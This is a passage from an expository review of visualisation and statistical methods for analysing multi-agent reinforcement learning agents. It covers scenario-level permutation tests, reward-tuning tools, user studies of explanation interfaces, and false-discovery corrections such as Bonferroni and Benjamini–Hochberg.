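N is the total number of units, K is the number with the penalty and n is the number brushed. The sum runs over every possible x from k upwards, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result depends heavily on whether a unit is an agent or a scenario:

| Unit | Total | Total with penalty | Brushed | Brushed with penalty | Probability by chance |
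|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 216 | 72 | 30 | 24 | about 1 in 50 million |
| Scenario | 72 | 24 | 10 | 8 | about 1 in 600 |

The second calculation is the right one, because the researcher assigned the penalty to whole scenarios and the three snakes in each one learned together. If one snake learns to circle the edge of the map, the others adapt to it, so all three are likely to end up in the same cluster for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Putting 300 snakes in each scenario would make the first probability far smaller without adding any scenarios.

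Clusters often contain only some of the snakes from a scenario. In that case, the analyst can shuffle the settings among whole scenarios thousands of times and count how often at least 24 of the brushed snakes end up with the penalty.

Both calculations assume that the analyst chose the cluster and the setting without knowing how they were related. An analyst who checks 20 clusters against three settings makes 60 comparisons. If these are independent and each has a 1 in 600 chance of looking this striking, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. Wrongly treating agents as the units would still give a probability of about 1 in 850,000 after 60 comparisons, which would also make the search seem harmless.

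If the association also holds in new scenarios, a balanced grid makes a causal explanation much stronger. Snakes don't choose their settings, and in a full grid the penalty appears equally often with every map size and game mode. If the researcher had used the penalty mostly on small maps, map size could be the real cause. Lee and colleagues don't say how they combined the settings of their 72 scenarios.

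### Tools for trying out changes

Some visualisation tools help users decide what to change next. He and colleagues demonstrated DynamicsExplorer in 2020 by testing their trained maze policy with 12 starting positions for the ball and 10 levels of friction. The tool grouped the ball's paths and showed the friction and starting position for each group. In some runs the ball got stuck, mostly at high friction. In others it rolled past a gate at low friction, but mainly when it started at the top right. This surprised the expert who had built the policy, because he expected the starting position not to matter.

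The researchers trained the policy for another 300 steps with the ball always starting at the top right, then repeated all the tests and found that the balls no longer rolled past the gate. Training with random starting positions took around 10,000 more steps to fix the same fault. This is good evidence that the tool helped them find a useful change, although they tried it on only one trained policy.

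*Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets users adjust the reward function. The reward is a weighted sum of several terms, and the user looks for weights that produce the desired behaviour. In the paper's example, a simulated walker has to do the splits, and the four terms reward a wide angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso.

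The software first trains a single policy that takes the reward weights as an extra input, so the policy can produce behaviour for many weights without retraining. It then plots the behaviours as points using t-SNE. When the user brushes some points, a linked chart shows their weights, and videos show what the walker does. In one cluster, with high weights for straight legs and a straight torso, the walker stayed rigid and fell over. In another, with high weights for the other two reward terms, it attempted the splits. The user explored this cluster, filtered out falls and bent legs, and settled on weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The software can then train the policy further with those weights.

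This process is quick, but it doesn't replace a controlled experiment because all the behaviours come from one network trained once. A walker trained from the start with particular weights might behave differently. The tool also handles only one agent. With four agents and separate weights for each, the user would have 16 weights to adjust, and changing one agent's weights could alter what the other three learn.

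Shi and colleagues tested the search method with simulated users, who looked for a target among 200 random points on a plane. After 15 queries, users who chose between clusters scored 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 on average, while users who compared two points at a time scored 0.90 to 0.93. But in the simulation, nearby points always represented similar behaviours, which a real t-SNE plot doesn't guarantee. Real users may also misjudge a group of videos.

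### New settings and unfamiliar partners

Even a well-designed experiment covers only the settings researchers tried. In a new setting, an agent may receive observations unlike any in its training, and the training rewards don't determine how it should respond. Small changes are often harmless. Baker and colleagues trained policies with up to three hiders and two ramps, then tested them with four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. But adding hiders makes it harder for all of them to stay out of sight, so reward alone doesn't show whether they kept the same strategy.

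After further training, agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than agents without this experience on three of five new tasks. On another task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had spent millions of episodes building forts. The researchers think the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be easily reused. Before the new training, the researchers had also reset the final layer of each network, which may have removed part of what the agents knew.

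New partners can change a group's behaviour even if the environment stays the same. Zhang and Zhao trained some cooperators alongside defectors that were learning, and others alongside defectors that moved at random. They then tested each group with both kinds of defector and measured how tightly the cooperators clustered, on a scale where random placement gives about 1:

| Cooperators' training partners | Tested with random defectors | Tested with trained defectors |
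|---|---|---|
| Learning defectors | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Random defectors | 24.7 | 45.6 |

The same trained defectors made one group of cooperators less clustered and the other much more clustered. For the second group, the total payoff also fell from 1,759 to 883. An analyst who had seen only the original partners together would have predicted the opposite effect.

Melting Pot, the collection of games that includes Commons Harvest, provides a standard way to test agents with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train agents in one of more than 50 environments, then test them there with agents they have not met, using more than 250 combinations of environment and partners. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 combinations held back for the final test.

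Tešić and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each entry's cooperative abilities from its scores and the kinds of cooperation each test required. The highest-scoring entries were more likely to do well where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-scoring entries appeared better at cooperating. The contest's organisers reported that the winner had used hand-written rules for particular environments.

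A good average score with unfamiliar partners can come from tests that an agent could pass on its own. To find out whether agents have learned to cooperate, researchers need to report results on tests that require cooperation separately from the others. They could also replace the partners with agents that stand still and check whether the score falls.

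## What people conclude when they use these tools

Charts often give researchers the ideas that they then test by retraining agents. Studies of people using such charts measure three outcomes: whether people like the tool, whether they answer questions correctly, and whether the patterns they report are real. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, all six experts found MARLens useful, including the professor who inferred cooperation from its chord diagram, but the diagram couldn't support her conclusion.

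### Whether people like the tool

Zhang and colleagues asked ten traffic engineering students who knew the basics of reinforcement learning to try MARLens. After a 20-minute demonstration, the students tried the system themselves and could ask for help. They then had to describe how training had gone, describe how the agents behaved and related to one another in the last episode, and explain the model's decision in a state of their choice. Finally, they rated statements about the system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was above 5.7 for every statement.

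Zhang and colleagues report the ratings and some comments, but not whether the students' descriptions were correct. Two students could both have given the system a 6 even if one wrote that the agents cooperated and the other that they ignored each other. The tool's developers gave the demonstration, which may have made the students reluctant to criticise it. The students rated no other tool, so we don't know how they would have rated an ordinary replay with a table of rewards. The comments are more useful than the average ratings for improving the design. For example, some students wanted an overview of each cluster of states.

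### Whether people answer questions correctly

A study of a single-agent tool did include a comparison. Mishra, Soni and colleagues, in *Why?* (2022), presented PolicyExplainer, which lets a user ask why an agent took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it takes a given action. Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used it to study a taxi that picks up a passenger on a small grid. They also used an interface that answered the same kinds of question in text. With each interface, they worked through nine explanations, said when they thought they understood, and told the researcher what the explanation meant. These are the average times:

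| Question | Charts (seconds) | Text (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
| Why not? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| When? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

The times for text leave out the explanations that students gave up on, so they understate the difficulty. The charts saved effort, and students rated them higher for understanding and trust, but every interpretation that students completed was correct with either interface.

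Users can also read an explanation correctly and still misunderstand the agent. PolicyExplainer bases its explanations on a decision tree trained to imitate the policy, so wherever the tree is wrong, even a careful reader will be wrong about the agent. Another of the tool's examples would have been a stricter test, because its robot can carry two boxes but has learned to carry only one at a time, and users don't know this in advance. All ten students explored this example and found it the most interesting, but Mishra and colleagues don't report how many worked out the robot's rule.

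In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng proposed a single diagram of a team's tasks and marked people's answers. Their software builds the diagram from one episode by going through each robot's list of completed tasks. It adds a box for each new task, or adds the robot's name to the existing box if another robot shared the task. It then draws an arrow from the robot's previous task, and finally deletes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

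Suppose robot 1 does task A and then C, robot 2 does B and then C, and robot 3 helps with B and then does D. The diagram has arrows from A to C, from B to C and from B to D. No path connects A with B, because no robot did both, so their order is unknown. The arrow from A to C means only that robot 1 did A before C in this episode, not that C required A.

The software also answers questions such as "When do robots 1 and 2 do task C?" It compares the points in many episodes where they do C with the points where they don't, and looks for the shortest logical rule that separates the two. The answer uses "must" where the order of tasks is known and "may" where it is unknown. Here, it might be that tasks A and B must be complete and task D may need to be.

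In the first of two studies, 20 people answered six questions using the team summaries and six using separate diagrams for each robot. Half started with the summaries and the rest with the diagrams. The summaries included a table of robots and tasks, a list of ordering rules and the three most frequent plans, but not the team diagram itself. The questions asked which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers out of six with the team summaries and 3.1 with the separate diagrams.

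Participants knew their scores before they rated the two kinds of summary, yet their ratings differed significantly only on completeness, and not on the other six qualities, which included understanding and trust. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the separate diagrams benefited from looking like familiar flowcharts. Ratings alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

The second study tested the answers to questions. Twenty-one people predicted what four robots would do on a map with four tasks. They got significantly more predictions right with the new explanations for all three types of question ("when", "why not" and "what next"). This time they also rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities.

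The comparison was not very demanding. Boggess and colleagues knew of no existing method for teams that act separately, so they compared theirs with adapted single-agent methods. These list each robot's habits but don't show how the habits fit together, which is what many of the questions were about.

The advantage may also shrink in larger environments. With nine robots and seven tasks, each of the 100 recorded episodes produced a different diagram, so the "most frequent" plan would have occurred only once. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanation of when the robots did a task contained 153 conditions, all qualified with "may". Nobody tested whether people could use such an explanation.

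### Whether the patterns are real

In all these studies, the researchers chose the questions. When analysts explore a map of behaviour clusters themselves, they choose what to look at and report, and can report a pattern that is only noise. To measure how often this happens, researchers need data in which they already know which patterns are real.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, generated data with known correlations. The records described the customers of an imaginary shop or the sleep of imaginary patients, with 10 or 12 attributes such as age and income. The researchers paired the attributes at random and correlated the two in each pair, but kept the pairs independent of one another. If a participant reported a link between age and income, the researchers could check whether they had created one.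 For more complicated claims, such as one about the average age in a region, they generated 100 million records from the same model and checked the claim against those.

The participants were 28 students who had all taken introductory statistics. They had up to 15 minutes with a tool that offered bar charts, heat maps, filtering and brushing, and the instructions asked them to write down "any reliable observations". They reported 155 observations in total:

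| | Pattern was real | Pattern was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reported a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| Participant reported no pattern | 1 | 35 |

In this study, participants claimed to see 119 patterns, of which 91 (76 per cent) were false. This false discovery rate is more relevant to someone deciding whether to act on a discovery than the figure usually quoted, that over 60 per cent of the insights were false. The usual figure covers all the observations, including correct statements that two things were unrelated. Participants with more statistical experience were not significantly more accurate.

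Zgraggen and colleagues then ran significance tests on what the participants had reported. When the researchers tested the same records that the participants had explored, and corrected for the number of reported observations, 11 per cent of the accepted patterns were still false. The participants had also made comparisons that they didn't report. The researchers identified 620 of these, four for every reported observation, by tracking eye movements and watching recordings of the sessions with each participant. Correcting for these comparisons too lowered the false discovery rate to about 5 or 6 per cent, and so did testing the reported observations on newly generated records.

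### Why the error rates differ

Other studies have found fewer errors. In *Characterizing Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Battle and Heer (2019) gave 27 users of Tableau, a popular charting program, questions about three datasets. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 20 per cent of their answers were wrong. One question asked which of four parts of an aircraft seemed to be damaged most often. The records contain the answer, so sampling noise can't make it false, whereas Zgraggen and colleagues' participants had to generalise about customers or patients from a sample of 300 or 1,000.

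The same distinction applies to agents. A careful analyst should rarely get a question like "Which junction stayed green longest in this episode?" wrong, because the answer is in the recording. But whether a step penalty makes snakes turn less is a question about agents that nobody has trained yet, and a chart of existing agents can easily mislead.

Sarma and colleagues tested this second kind of judgement and made mistakes costly. In their online experiment, 180 people decided which sales regions were profitable. Each region had 200 shops, but participants saw the profits of only 20. They judged 12, 16 or 20 regions at a time and received points for each decision:

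| | Region profitable | Region not profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as profitable | +50 | −150 |
| Marked as not profitable | −40 | +10 |

If the probability that a region is profitable is p, marking it as profitable earns 50p − 150(1 − p) points on average, and marking it as not profitable earns 10(1 − p) − 40p. Marking it as profitable earns more only when p is above 0.64, so participants had a reason to be cautious.

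A third of the participants saw each shop as a dot, a third saw the average profit with an interval around it, and the rest saw a curve of the likely values of the average. The false discovery rate was 39 per cent with intervals and 34 per cent with curves. Testing every region separately, without correcting for the number of tests, would have given about 45 per cent. People who saw only dots did worse than that. Many of them had counted the dots above and below zero, which ignores how far each dot is from zero.

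Sarma and colleagues argue that Zgraggen and colleagues' participants had no reason to limit how many insights they reported, and might have assumed that more were better. This is plausible, but everyone in the later experiment had the same incentives, so that experiment can't show how much the incentives helped. It gives better evidence for the displays, because the researchers assigned those at random.

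The two studies also differed in how many patterns there were to find. If a share π of the possible patterns is real, and a person reports a share b of the real ones and a share a of the others, the false discovery rate is about

FDR = (1 − π)a / [(1 − π)a + πb]

About 30 per cent of the regions in Sarma and colleagues' study were profitable. In Zgraggen and colleagues' data, only six of the 66 pairs formed by 12 attributes, or 9 per cent, were really related. Someone who reports 80 per cent of real patterns and 20 per cent of unreal ones would have a false discovery rate of 37 per cent if 30 per cent of the patterns were real, and 69 per cent if 10 per cent were real. The studies' false discovery rates could therefore differ widely even if their participants were equally careful.

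None of these three experiments involved trained agents, and no single error rate applies to tools such as MARLViz. But an analyst who compares many features with many settings, few of which matter, is working under conditions closer to those that produced the highest error rate.

### 120 pairs of Pommerman measures

Agarwal and colleagues' 13 Pommerman behaviours and three match results form 120 pairs. If none were related, about six would still pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. (The three pairs of match results must be related, because wins, losses and ties always add up to 50.) If the pairs were also independent of one another, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8 per cent.

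When a user selects a behaviour, the tool searches for another that is highly correlated with it and names that behaviour in the caption. If the selected behaviour is unrelated to the other 12 and the caption names the strongest correlation, the chance that this correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The user sees one correlation and may not realise that the software chose it from 12.

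The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. For 120 pairs, the p-value must be below 0.00042, which with 12 points requires a correlation beyond about ±0.85. The correlation of −0.812 between idling and laying bombs has a p-value of about 0.0013, so it would not be significant after the correction.

Bonferroni limits the chance of making even one false discovery, and this strictness causes it to miss many real patterns. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the patterns the analyst accepts. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

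p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) q

where q is the acceptable share, here 5 per cent. The analyst then accepts the patterns with the k smallest p-values. In this invented example, the other 115 p-values are all above their thresholds:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold (rank × 0.05 / 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00042 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00083 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.00167 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.00208 |

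The largest rank that meets its threshold is 4, so the analyst accepts four patterns, including the third, which misses its own threshold. Whether a correlation with a p-value of 0.0013 passes therefore depends on the other results. It would fail if it were the only small p-value among the 120. Bonferroni would accept only the first of the four patterns.

The same correction applies to user studies. In Boggess and colleagues' first study, the smallest p-value among the seven ratings was about 0.04, for completeness. The threshold for the smallest of seven is 0.007, so the difference in completeness isn't significant after the correction. In their second study, all seven p-values were at most 0.02, and all seven differences remain significant. The improvements in accuracy don't depend on this correction.

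The correction's standard guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but pairs that share a behaviour can depend on one another in more complicated ways. More seriously, the correction can't fix p-values that were too small to begin with, such as those for Pommerman, which were calculated as if successive stages of one training run were independent.

It also requires a complete list of the comparisons. An analyst who brushes a cluster, sees nothing unusual in its settings and moves on has made a comparison that belongs on the list. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, describe a related problem, in which the analyst's next step depends on what the last chart looked like. Even someone who runs a single test may have chosen it because of how the data looked, and would have tested something else if the data had been different.

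*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) proposes building the control into the software, because a few clicks can test many hypotheses without the user noticing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, which doesn't suit someone who explores step by step. One alternative, alpha-investing, starts with a set allowance for error. Each test uses up some of it, and each discovery adds some back. The hard part is guessing what the user is comparing, because someone looking at two bar charts may be comparing their averages, shapes or spread.

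### New matches and new training runs

An analyst who tests patterns on held-out episodes doesn't need to count every comparison made by eye. The analyst explores one set of recordings freely, writes down a short list of patterns, and tests only those on recordings nobody has looked at. With four patterns on the list, even the strict Bonferroni correction requires only a p-value below 0.0125, compared with 0.00042 for all 120 pairs.

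In many fields, it is hard to get separate data for testing a conclusion, because splitting a dataset leaves less evidence in each half and collecting more may take years. But researchers who train agents can record as many new matches as they like if they have saved the policies.

New matches can confirm only some claims. Suppose the analyst explores 25 of the 50 Pommerman matches from each stage and holds back the other 25. If the team idled less at stages when it laid more bombs, the held-back matches will probably show the same pattern, because the same saved policies played them. This rules out luck in the individual matches, but the pattern could still be an accident of that one training run.

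To support a claim about training in general, the analyst has to hold out whole training runs. One simple test is to train ten more teams with new seeds and calculate the correlation between idling and bombs separately in each. If the correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative in any run, the chance of all ten being negative would be 1 in 1,024. This test counts each run once, so dependence between the stages within a run doesn't affect it.

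### When a false lead does no harm

Developers of visualisation tools can reply that exploration is meant to produce hypotheses, so false ones are to be expected. The statistician John Tukey, who popularised exploratory data analysis in the 1960s and 1970s, compared it to a detective following hunches and leaving the verdict to a jury. But Pu and Kay recall that he also called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

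The reply holds when someone tests the hunch on other data before relying on it, and when little is lost if the hunch is wrong. In DynamicsExplorer, He and colleagues met both conditions fairly well, since they needed only 300 more training steps to test their hunch about the ball's starting position.

It doesn't hold when the hunch becomes the conclusion, as it did in the MARLViz demonstration. A false lead can also steer the rest of an analysis. In a study by Zgraggen and colleagues, one participant wrongly concluded that people who fell asleep faster slept better, then spent the rest of her session looking for things that might affect how quickly people fell asleep.

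One clear recording can establish that an agent is capable of a behaviour, without statistical confirmation. For example, *Backplay* (2018) describes an agent that learned to "throw" bombs in Pommerman, which no earlier competitor had done. Finding out how often the agent does this, or whether agents trained with other seeds would learn it, takes more than one recording.

How many false leads to tolerate depends on how harmful it is to miss a real one. In Sarma and colleagues' experiment, the displays that reduced false discoveries also led people to miss more of the profitable regions. If people had lost 400 points instead of 40 for missing a profitable region, they would have scored better on average by marking any region with more than a 26 per cent chance of being profitable. An engineer looking for dangerous faults in traffic lights might reasonably investigate patterns that are too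 weak for a researcher to publish.

Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, doubt that analysts can keep exploration and confirmation apart. A chart can surprise a person only if they expected something else, and comparing the chart with that expectation is a rough test. They suggest that software should make the expectation visible, for example by showing the data beside what they would look like if the variables were unrelated.

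MARLViz could do this with a line-up. The software would colour the map of snakes by reward function, then make 19 copies in which it shuffles the reward functions among whole scenarios. Someone who hasn't seen the real map would look at all 20 and pick the one that stands out. If reward functions had nothing to do with behaviour, they would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real map. The map's features would have to exclude reward amounts, because those could reveal which map is real.
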